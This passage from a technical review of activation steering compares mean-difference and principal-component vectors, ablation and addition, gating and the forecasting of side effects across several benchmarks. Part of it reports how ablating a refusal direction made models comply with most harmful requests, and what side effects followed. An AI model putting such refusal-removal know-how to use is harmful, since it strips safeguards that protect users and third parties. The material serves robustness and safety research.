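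The mean difference again beat both forms of PCA, and this time short vectors probably don't explain the result. In the 9-billion-parameter model, PCA reduced fluency in English more than the mean difference did, yet added only about a quarter as much of the concept to the text. PCA steered the model strongly enough to damage the text, but largely in the wrong direction. For PCA and LAT in this model, the best strength was also the highest one tested, so stronger steering might have added more of the concept, though it would probably also have reduced fluency further.

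The mean difference did not do well in absolute terms either. In English, it raised the concept score by less than half a point on a scale of 0 to 2, and in the smaller model it lost almost as much in relevance and fluency as it gained in concept. Layer 20 may have been a poor choice for that model, because it lies 77% of the way through the network, compared with 48% in the larger model, and most of the best layers in Raj's search were closer to the middle.

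Changing the language hardly reduced how much of the concept steering added, but it increased the damage to relevance and fluency. With the mean-difference vector, the smaller model's losses of relevance and fluency both more than doubled, which cut its gain in overall score by about half. The larger model kept 88% of its overall gain. An experimenter who tunes a vector on English prompts could easily miss this damage, because the concept still appears in the output.

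The mean difference also needed relatively little data. Yang and colleagues found that, in the larger model, it kept a fairly large share of its full effect with a few examples, while several trained methods needed many more. A separate test used 24 labelled examples per concept instead of 144 and repeated the calculation on five different samples. In this test, the mean difference raised the larger model's overall score by 0.21, compared with 0.06 for PCA and 0.04 for LAT.

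In the smaller model, the gain was only 0.03, about the same as the typical variation between samples (0.04). PCA and LAT gained less than 0.01. These figures aren't exactly comparable with those in the table because the text-generation settings differed, but they suggest that two dozen examples may be too few for a weak model. This fits Braun's finding that the direction of a mean-difference vector usually takes about 100 pairs to settle.

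### Steering compared with prompting

In the table, prompting raised the concept score at least twice as much as the mean difference did, and reduced relevance and fluency much less. To compare side effects more widely, Yang and colleagues combined eleven measures, including knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias, unsafe answers and refusals of harmless requests. They divided each measure's loss by the range of its scale and averaged the results. A combined side effect of 0.10 therefore means an average loss of 10% of the scale.

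No activation-editing method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without a larger combined side effect. A-PSR, one of the strongest methods, learns a direction at every layer and adjusts how far to push each token. In the 9-billion-parameter model, it raised concept expression by 1.30 points with a combined side effect of 0.12. Methods that learn from feedback, as A-PSR does, generally had fewer side effects for the same gain than methods that compute a direction directly from activations, such as the mean difference and PCA.

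The result could have depended on giving all eleven measures equal weight, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of draws from a uniform distribution, no other method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When they put most of the weight on a few measures, this share fell to 89% in the smaller model and 92% in the larger one. So prompting is hard to beat overall, but another method can be better for someone who cares about only one or two kinds of side effects.

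Side effects generally grew with steering strength, as the analysis by Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggests. But weak steering with some vectors slightly raised the smaller model's accuracy on MMLU, and reversing those vectors removed the improvement or lowered accuracy below the unsteered level. A small random disturbance would not behave this way, so some of these directions seem to overlap with whatever the model uses to answer the questions.

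SteerScope may favour prompting, since its concepts come with short descriptions that a prompt can repeat. A direction could be more useful for something that is easy to show in examples but hard to put into words. The scores also rely on an imperfect judge. In AxBench's check, the judge's ratings correlated at 0.58 with people's ratings, about the same as one person's ratings with another's (0.57).

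None of the 23 methods projects a direction out, so the benchmark can't be used to choose between a mean difference and a principal component for ablation.

### Steering the output language

Two studies from 2026 test whether a vector can make a model answer in a particular language. Success is easier to measure for language than for most concepts, because software can identify the language of the output. In both studies, the mean difference beat PCA by a wide margin, but neither study applied PCA to contrastive data.

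*CLaS-Bench* (2026) covers 32 languages with 70 questions, whose translations were checked by native speakers. Its score is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the target language and the answers' relevance to the question. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, steering with the mean difference averaged 84.5 out of 100, and steering with PCA averaged 15.1. Both vectors had length one before scaling, and each method used its best settings, so unequal lengths cannot explain the gap.

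The form of PCA can. *CLaS-Bench* computes the top 20 principal components of text in the target language alone, after subtracting the mean. With these components as the columns of U, the intervention is

h' = h + α UUᵀh / ‖UUᵀh‖.

UUᵀh is the part of the current activation that already lies in the 20-dimensional space, so if the question is in German and the target is French, the method strengthens part of the activation for German text. Subtracting the mean removed the average French activation, which would show how French differs from German. So this is a poor test of whether the top component of paired differences could steer language.

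The mean difference also did poorly on some languages, scoring only 8.5 for Tibetan, 15.6 for Maltese and 32.9 for Georgian. An English instruction to answer in the target language did much better on all three and averaged 67.7 over all languages.

*LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) used two tasks on three Gemma and Llama models. In the first, the model had to translate an English sentence without being told the target language, so only the vector could supply it. The score is the share of outputs in the right language multiplied by BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. In the second, the model had to read an English passage and answer a question about it in the target language. The score is F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. The table gives averages over the three models.

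| Task | No steering | PCA | Mean difference | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, into 12 languages | 1.6 | 2.6 | 20.5 | 30.8 |
| Answers to questions, in 5 languages | 13.2 | 12.6 | 18.9 | 10.8 |

PCA was barely better than doing nothing on translation and slightly worse on the questions. As in *CLaS-Bench*, PCA used only text in the target language, while the mean difference used parallel sentences, which are close to ideal contrastive pairs because they have the same meaning in different languages.

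Steering can work without parallel sentences, however. Wong and colleagues' own method also starts from text in one language, and it averaged 21.8 on translation. It gets its contrast by discarding the sparse-autoencoder features that are also active on random tokens. PCA of one language has no such step, so features common to all text can dominate the result.

Prompting beat every vector on translation but lost to all of them on the questions, apparently because of the long English passage. Wong and colleagues read the prompted answers and found that the models had almost always replied in English despite the instruction. SteerScope's result in favour of prompting may therefore not hold when the rest of the prompt strongly encourages a different behaviour.

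### The same directions, added and removed

*Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a 2023 forum post, is unusual in testing the same directions by both addition and projection. The researchers tested Llama 2 7B Chat on pairs of short scenarios, one more pleasant than the other. They used a template to ask about the amount of happiness in each scenario, and computed directions from about 6,850 training examples. Their methods included the mean difference, PCA of all the activations, PCA of paired differences, a linear classifier, and the "Love" minus "Hate" vector.

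Classification was a weak test of the directions. The researchers checked whether each direction gave the more pleasant scenario in a pair the higher score. The trained classifier was right about 83% of the time and "Love" minus "Hate" about 78%, but even random directions were right around 60% of the time in later layers.

To test steering, they added and subtracted each vector while the model continued a scenario, then used a separate model to compare how positive the two continuations were. At each layer, they scaled every vector to half the length of the mean difference. Most of the directions worked, and they worked best in the middle layers. The classifier's direction had been the best at classification but steered clearly worse than the others in later layers. With equal lengths and a template that drew attention to the concept, PCA did not fail as it had in Im and Li's experiments.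 At layer 15, all the directions except the classifier's were similar to one another.

The methods differed much more under projection. The researchers removed each direction from the activations at one layer and trained a new classifier to find any remaining information about pleasantness. Removing the mean difference worked about as well as LEACE, and removing the top component of paired differences also worked well. PCA of all the activations did poorly. Removing the classifier's direction or "Love" minus "Hate" made no visible difference.

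Removal is the harder test because it requires closer alignment with the mean difference than addition does. Suppose a principal component has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the mean difference. Adding it produces 95% of the shift along the mean difference that a perfectly aligned vector of the same length would. But projecting it out leaves the class means √(1 − 0.95²), or about 31%, of their original distance apart, and a classifier can still use that remaining separation.

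PCA of paired differences may have done well because of how the dataset orders its pairs. The more pleasant scenario comes first in some pairs and second in others. If the researchers subtracted in the listed order, the differences had mixed signs, which would have kept centring from removing the direction they share, as alternating signs do in Zou and colleagues' recipe.

The removal test measured what a new classifier could read from the activations after the projection, but did not measure the effect on the model's writing. Even by this measure, removing the mean difference was less complete than the theory might suggest. A classifier trained on the examples used to compute the direction did no better than chance, as the theorem in *LEACE* guarantees, but one trained on fresh examples from the same dataset did somewhat better than chance.

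## Side effects of ablation and addition on other behaviours

Arditi and colleagues measured how ablation changes a model's prediction loss and test scores. But a model can keep its test scores and still flatter its users more or judge moral questions differently. SteerScope tests some such behaviours, but not under ablation. In the SteeringSafety benchmark, Siu and colleagues apply ablation, affine ablation and addition to the same models, with the same target behaviours, and measure the effects on other behaviours.

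### Models and behaviours

The three main models are the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The benchmark has 18 datasets in nine groups, called perspectives.

| Perspective | What the datasets test |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Whether the model declines harmful requests |
| Implicit bias | Whether its answers rely on demographic stereotypes |
| Explicit bias | Whether it agrees with toxic statements about groups of people |
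| Intrinsic hallucination | Whether its answers stay faithful to a text in the prompt |
| Extrinsic hallucination | Whether it answers factual questions correctly without such a text |
| Social behaviours | Sycophancy, favouring certain brands, posing as human-like, and prolonging conversations |
| Reasoning | Simple and expert-level science questions, and questions about long documents |
| Epistemic integrity | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and whether the model distorts an opinion it has to rephrase |
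| Normative judgement | Short moral dilemmas, and agreement with left- or right-leaning statements |

Siu and colleagues steer only the first five, for which they have enough contrastive examples, and measure the effect on all nine. They try to improve the model on bias and hallucination, but they suppress refusal to find out how robust it is, so a high "effectiveness" score for refusal means that the model answered more harmful requests. They don't test increasing refusal because adding a refusal vector is known to make models refuse everything, and the unsteered models already comply with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests.

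### Effectiveness and entanglement

Let y_d be the unsteered model's score on dataset d, from 0 to 1, and y′_d its score under steering. Effectiveness is the average share of the possible improvement that steering achieves on the target datasets, P_main:

Effectiveness = (1/|P_main|) Σ_d (y′_d − y_d) / (1 − y_d).

Entanglement is the root-mean-square change on the datasets of all other perspectives, P_ood:

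Entanglement = √[(1/|P_ood|) Σ_d (y′_d − y_d)²].

Suppose steering raises the target score from 0.60 to 0.70 and changes four other scores by −0.10, +0.02, 0 and −0.02. Effectiveness is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. The squared changes add up to 0.0108, so entanglement is √(0.0108/4), or about 0.052. Siu and colleagues compare methods by the ratio of effectiveness to entanglement, which is about 4.8 here. Because the changes are squared, the 0.10 loss accounts for 93% of the sum, and a 0.10 improvement would have counted equally.

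The ratio can be misleading because effectiveness depends on how much room the target score had to improve, but entanglement does not. If the target score had started at 0.90, a rise of only 0.02 would have given an effectiveness of 0.20, nearly as much as the rise of 0.10 gave in the example. A recipe that changes almost nothing can also get a high ratio, since its entanglement is tiny. The ratio is therefore most useful for comparing recipes on one target in one model, and even then only alongside the size of the effect.

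For each recipe, Siu and colleagues test every second layer between 25% and 80% of the model's depth and, if the recipe uses addition, a range of coefficients. They discard any setting that changes the model's next-token predictions on ordinary Alpaca instructions by an average KL divergence above 0.1, then keep the remaining setting with the best validation score. Arditi and colleagues applied this limit only to ablation, whereas SteeringSafety also applies it to addition.

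The filter tests only the prediction right after the prompt. A setting can pass it and still alter the rest of a long answer, or the answers to prompts unlike those in Alpaca. For refusal in Gemma, no candidate for DIM (a mean difference, ablated at every layer) passed the filter, so DIM has no score there. ACE, which ablates a mean difference to a reference level at one layer, did pass.

### Which recipe did best on which target

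The table gives the ratio of effectiveness to entanglement for each target and model. A negative ratio means that steering moved the target in the wrong direction. Of the three recipes that use addition, CAA adds a mean difference, while PCA and LAT add a principal component.

| Target | Model | DIM | ACE | CAA | PCA | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Gemma | none | 5.96 | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.73 |
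| Refusal | Llama | 6.70 | 7.91 | 0.90 | 0.54 | −0.29 |
| Refusal | Qwen | 4.62 | 9.68 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Hallucination | Gemma | −0.66 | −0.96 | 0.04 | −0.79 | −0.31 |
| Hallucination | Llama | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.76 | 0.20 |
| Hallucination | Qwen | 0.49 | 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Bias | Gemma | 5.22 | 2.00 | −0.41 | 1.77 | 7.05 |
| Bias | Llama | 5.61 | 4.19 | 4.26 | 2.13 | 1.42 |
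| Bias | Qwen | 6.88 | 2.15 | −0.05 | 5.31 | 8.37 |

On refusal, both forms of ablation have much better ratios of effect to entanglement than all three forms of addition. ACE has a better ratio than DIM wherever both have a score, but DIM had the larger effect. In validation, DIM got Llama and Qwen to comply with 80% and 78% of harmful requests, and ACE with 65% and 61%. Dividing these figures by the ratios gives a rough entanglement of 12 and 17 percentage points for DIM, against 8 and 6 for ACE. The reference level may make ablation gentler, or ACE may intervene less because it works at one layer instead of all of them. Distinguishing these explanations would require a comparison at equal effect.

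On hallucination, PCA has the best ratio in Llama (1.76) and ACE has the best in Qwen (1.20), while no method works in Gemma. Steering hardly changed extrinsic hallucination in Gemma or Qwen. In Llama, CAA and PCA raised accuracy by about half, to only about 11% of the validation questions.

No recipe is consistently best on bias, as LAT leads in Gemma and Qwen but comes last in Llama. These high ratios also come from small effects, since the models' scores were already high and no recipe closed as much as 20% of the gap to a perfect score.

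Siu and colleagues repeated the tests on two smaller Qwen models and describe the ranking of methods as stable across sizes. The top method does stay the same on some measures, such as bias, where LAT has the best ratio in all three Qwen models. But DIM's ratio on bias is −2.75 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.54 at 3 billion and 6.88 at 7 billion, so a method's result in a small model is a poor guide to its result in a larger one.

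### Which other behaviours change

The next table shows entanglement in percentage points for each steered target, averaged over recipes and models. The figure in brackets is the share from harmful changes, calculated from the squared values. It leaves out the political statements, for which neither direction counts as harm, so for normative judgement it covers only the moral dilemmas.

| Behaviour measured | Refusal steered | Hallucination steered | Bias steered |
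|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Normative judgement | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Hallucination | 3.2 (72%) | – | 2.2 (52%) |
| Bias | 2.8 (88%) | 2.9 (83%) | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |
| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |

Social behaviours and moral judgement change most, whichever target is steered. The largest single fall in a social behaviour was 76%, and the largest in moral judgement under refusal steering was 26%. The averages in the refusal column probably understate the side effects of suppressing refusal, because they include three recipes that hardly affected refusal.

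Of 990 individual changes outside the steered target, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes were about half of the total but accounted for 84.3% of squared entanglement, which implies that a typical harmful change was nearly twice as large as a typical beneficial one.

Some of the measured change must be noise. Each social behaviour has only about 110 prompts, so one altered verdict moves the score by 0.9 points, and because the changes are squared, chance gains and losses don't cancel out. The verdicts come from GPT-4o, whose agreement with human annotators on these behaviours is good but imperfect (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But noise would produce gains about as often as losses, so it can't explain the result when refusal was the target, where 99% of squared entanglement on social behaviours came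 from losses. For bias and hallucination steering, where the share from losses is closer to 60%, noise may account for a good part of the total.

The stable reasoning scores are weak evidence that steering leaves reasoning intact, because the models had to produce only a single token, the letter of an answer. In Raj's study, steering did far more harm on school mathematics, where the model has to write out a solution. The long-document result is even weaker evidence. Steering never changed that score by more than 6.1 points, but the unsteered Llama model got only 26.1% on questions with four options, where guessing would get about 25%, so its score had almost no room to fall.

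Steering shifted political statements by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model and the recipe. Steering against intrinsic hallucination moved Gemma to the left and Llama to the right. These shifts are weak evidence of what the models would tell a user. In the standard runs, about two thirds of Llama's answers on this dataset were not valid choices, so Siu and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two answer letters instead.

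The side effects of suppressing refusal also varied by model. In Llama, explicit bias and moral judgement became much worse, while in Qwen they hardly changed. A model that answers harmful requests therefore doesn't necessarily endorse toxic statements when asked about them. Epistemic integrity was the only group that mostly improved, with 30% of side effects harmful. Arditi and colleagues found that ablating refusal lowered TruthfulQA scores in all 13 of their models. The two results need not conflict, because epistemic integrity also includes the rephrasing test, and SteeringSafety turns TruthfulQA into a choice between one true and one false statement.

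### Why the recipes differ

The five recipes differ in several choices at once, so a gap between two of them cannot be attributed to any one choice. The results do show that ablation is not better than addition for every target, since DIM and ACE use ablation but trail PCA on hallucination in Llama. Using the mean difference is also not enough by itself to succeed on refusal, because CAA uses it too and has almost no effect.

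CAA's failure is odd because, in Arditi and colleagues' experiments, subtracting a mean difference at one layer reduced refusal about as much as ablation did. The KL filter didn't cause the failure, since the search chose the same setting for CAA without it in all three models. The remaining possible explanations are the question format, the restriction to tokens after the instruction, and the length of the vector. In the CAA format, the model has to classify an instruction as harmful or not, and the direction for that judgement may differ from the one for refusing.

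In SteeringSafety, every direction has length 1 and the coefficients range from −3 to 3, so an added vector has a length of at most 3 at any layer. This makes the comparison between CAA and PCA fair, but the comparison between addition and ablation less so, because ablation removes however much of the direction an activation contains, which can be more than 3. Arditi and colleagues, by contrast, subtracted their vectors at full length.

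The limit seems to have affected the results. For intrinsic hallucination, all six searches for additive recipes in Gemma and Qwen ended at 3 or −3, the edges of the range, so a longer vector might have scored better. In Llama, the KL filter was the tighter constraint. Without it, the validation score on intrinsic hallucination rose from 0.49 to 0.66 for PCA and from 0.43 to 0.65 for LAT. On refusal, the compliance rate rose from 7% to 52% for PCA and from 1% to 58% for LAT. These two recipes therefore scored low on refusal in Llama because they could not suppress it without disturbing ordinary answers, not because their directions were unrelated to it.

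Siu and colleagues offer three explanations for the differences between methods, and say that their data can't separate them:

- Mean differences should work best when one direction separates the two classes cleanly. This is plausible for refusal, which a model either does or doesn't do, and less so for hallucination, which covers several kinds of error.
- Principal components should work best when the concept is the main source of variation in the examples. They may suit a diffuse concept such as hallucination, but they also pick up unrelated variation, which would increase side effects.
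- Steering only the tokens after the instruction, as CAA does, should limit side effects but also weaken the effect on the target when the relevant computation happens elsewhere.

They add that if any one of these explanations were complete, the methods would rank the same for every target. But the first two imply that the ranking depends on the target. The second also fails to account for the fact that a single principal component is one direction, just like a mean difference, so it can't cover a diffuse concept more fully, though it may happen to point in a more useful direction.

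Two cases suggest that side effects depend on the direction at least as much as on the operation. When the target was extrinsic hallucination in Llama, PCA and CAA both added a vector, but PCA reduced intrinsic hallucination while CAA made it worse. In an extra experiment that steered Llama towards better moral judgement, ACE ablated a mean-difference direction and CAA added one, yet both reduced intrinsic hallucination and increased extrinsic hallucination and both kinds of bias. These are only single cases, and the methods also differ in their prompts. A proper test would ablate and add the same direction, which the benchmark's software allows.

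### Superposition as a possible cause

Siu and colleagues suggest that side effects occur because of superposition. On this hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts cannot all be at right angles, and moving an activation along one direction also moves it along others.

Let û be the direction of another concept. Adding αv̂ to an activation h changes its component along û by α(v̂ᵀû), and ablating r̂ changes it by −(r̂ᵀh)(r̂ᵀû). If û has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with both v̂ and r̂, addition with α = 3 shifts the other concept by 0.6 on every prompt. Ablation shifts it by −0.1 if the activation's component along r̂ is 0.5, and by −1 if it is 5. If superposition were the cause of the side effects, addition would produce them on every prompt, while ablation would produce them mainly on prompts with a large component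 along r̂.

Siu and colleagues present this as a hypothesis consistent with their results. To test it, one would have to identify the overlapping features in a particular case and show that the steering direction contains them. The simple version of the hypothesis also implies that the more similar two directions are, the more steering one should affect the other, and that the effect should be equal both ways. They did not check this prediction.

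### Steering only the prompts that need it

If the harm comes from steering prompts that have nothing to do with the target, a natural remedy is to leave those prompts alone. Conditional activation steering, or CAST, does this with a gate. It compares the prompt's activation with a condition vector c and intervenes only if their cosine similarity passes a threshold τ. For addition,

h' = h + gαv, where g = 1 if cos(h_prompt, c) > τ, and g = 0 otherwise.

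With a threshold of 0.10, a prompt with a similarity of 0.14 gets the full intervention, and one with 0.03 gets none, so the model answers it as it would without steering. Depending on which way the vector points, the intervention may instead apply below the threshold. The gate also works with ablation. SteeringSafety uses one of the candidate steering directions as the condition vector and sets the threshold to distinguish target prompts from Alpaca instructions.

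This part of the benchmark supports firmer conclusions than the comparison between recipes, because it runs each recipe with the KL filter, without the filter, and with a gate instead of the filter. The gated runs mostly use the same layer and coefficient as the unfiltered ones, so the gate is nearly the only difference between them.

Removing the filter made steering more effective on refusal and hallucination, but often more than doubled entanglement. On refusal, adding the gate kept the extra effectiveness and returned entanglement to about the level of the filtered runs. On hallucination, the gated runs were usually the most effective of the three and had only slightly more entanglement than the filtered runs. In Gemma, gated DIM cut hallucinations by 54.5% on prompts whose source text contradicts itself.

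Even when steering against intrinsic hallucination was gated, Llama complied with more harmful requests, showed far more explicit bias and did worse on moral dilemmas.

On bias, gating did worse than the KL filter. Siu and colleagues explain that bias prompts resemble Alpaca instructions, so the gate opens too often. Their F1 scores for the gates, where 1 means that every prompt was sorted correctly, only partly fit this explanation. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.98 for implicit bias and from 0.70 to 0.95 for extrinsic hallucination, where gating helped. The gate may instead be responding to the format of the questions. Both bias datasets consist of questions with fixed answer options, as do the tests of reasoning, misconceptions and moral judgement. A gate that only distinguishes such questions from Alpaca's open instructions would open for all of them. Calibrating the threshold on a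 wider range of ordinary prompts would test this.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues replace the all-or-nothing decision with a gradual one, made separately for each token and layer. At each layer they train a logistic classifier g(h), with values between 0 and 1, to tell unwanted text from a control set of neutral text. If T(h) is the steered activation, the model continues with

h' = (1 − g(h))h + g(h)T(h).

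Scaling the intervention by g(h) changes addition to h + g(h)αv and makes ablation remove a fraction g(h) of the component along r̂. A token with g = 0.1 receives a tenth of the full intervention.

Nobody has labelled which tokens make a toxic sentence toxic, so the classifier is trained on the average activation of each text and then applied to single tokens. PCA has another purpose here. It first reduces the activations to a few principal components, which makes the classifier less likely to fit noise. The method reportedly reduces toxicity more than CAST does and preserves more of the model's performance. The gate never closes completely, so neutral text is still steered slightly.

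### Predicting side effects before steering

Gating reduces side effects but doesn't show where to look for the remaining ones. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (August 2026), Ong, Sim and colleagues tried to predict side effects. They studied 67 behaviours, such as empathy, humour, asking for clarification and giving examples, in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B.

For each behaviour, the study computed a mean-difference vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it at every token in one middle layer. It used five coefficients that kept the text coherent, and generated four answers to each of 96 prompts at each coefficient. Another language model rated every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is the slope of the rating for j against the coefficient for i. Depending on the model, 47 to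 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were computed for, and the analysis of side effects uses only these.

The largest vectors that kept the output coherent were between 0.8% and 6% of the average activation's length in Gemma 3 4B, but between 30% and 80% in Qwen. This difference is relevant to the problem of length in SteeringSafety, because a fixed maximum such as 3 can be ample in one model and negligible in another.

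Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, and the median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of coefficients. In a small control test, random directions moved the ratings by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

Many of these effects reflect a single pattern, which explained about 64% of the variation. Some vectors made the models elaborate, with more examples, explanations and unrequested suggestions, and others made them terse. An evaluation with dozens of separate measures may therefore count the same change many times. Answer length alone explained at most 19% of the effects. About half of the significant effects remained largely the same after Ong and colleagues removed the pattern.

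They then tested the common assumption that similar directions have similar effects. Cosine similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refined versions explained at most 23%. One reason is that steering towards one behaviour often affects a second behaviour differently from how steering towards the second affects the first. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18–26% did so with opposite signs. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict both effects correctly. This asymmetry is also evidence against the simple version of the superposition hypothesis, in which overlap between steering directions alone determines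 the effect.

In these models, a vector's similarity to the refusal direction had no positive correlation with its measured effect on refusal. Anyone who takes low similarity as evidence that a vector is safe to use could therefore be misled.

The size of a side effect depends more on which behaviour is measured than on which is steered. The measured behaviour explained 34–49% of the variation in size, and the steered behaviour only 5–15%. Some behaviours therefore change whichever behaviour is steered. The same seems to hold in SteeringSafety, where social behaviours and moral judgement change most in every column of the results. An evaluation could start with the behaviours that earlier interventions changed most.

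To predict whether a behaviour will increase or decrease, Ong and colleagues use only text from the unsteered model. For each behaviour j, they train a linear probe rⱼ that predicts its rating from activations a few layers after the steering layer. They also fit a matrix W that predicts those later activations from the ones at the steering layer. The forecast for steering with vᵢ is then

(Wvᵢ)ᵀrⱼ,

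which is the change that the probe for j would register after the vector has passed through the layers in between.

The forecast effect of steering A on B can differ from that of steering B on A, because each forecast uses the steering vector for one behaviour and the probe for the other. Suppose that W changes nothing, behaviour A has the vector (1, 0) and the probe (1, −1), and behaviour B has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and the probe (0.5, 0.5). Steering A raises B by 0.5, but steering B changes A by 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Each vector still raises its own behaviour, and the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.6 whichever behaviour is steered.

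The forecasts had rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured side effects on behaviours held out from the fitting, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. The improvement was statistically significant in five of six tests. For the 10% of effects predicted to be largest, the forecasts had the correct sign in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign.

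That last comparison slightly overstates the forecast's advantage, because cosine similarity got the sign right in 66–75% of its own top tenth, and the difference between the two methods is within the margin of error. The forecast's clearer advantages are that it ranks side effects better and covers behaviours for which no working steering vector exists. It is still far from accurate. Even when Ong and colleagues ran the intervention and gave the probes the real change in activations, the correlations reached only 0.27 to 0.45, so most of the error lies in the probes. The ratings are also uncertain, because a human rater's scores matched the judge model's closely enough to meet the study's own standard on only 4 of the 15 behaviours checked.

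Ong and colleagues tested only the addition of mean differences. Their results probably carry over to one form of PCA, since the first principal component of the uncentred paired differences almost coincided with the mean difference in their data. The side effects of ablation are harder to predict. Ablation changes an activation by −(r̂ᵀh)r̂, so the same formula would give −(r̂ᵀh)(Wr̂)ᵀrⱼ, which depends on the prompt through r̂ᵀh and can change sign from one prompt to the next. A prediction would therefore have to specify the kind of text as well as the direction.
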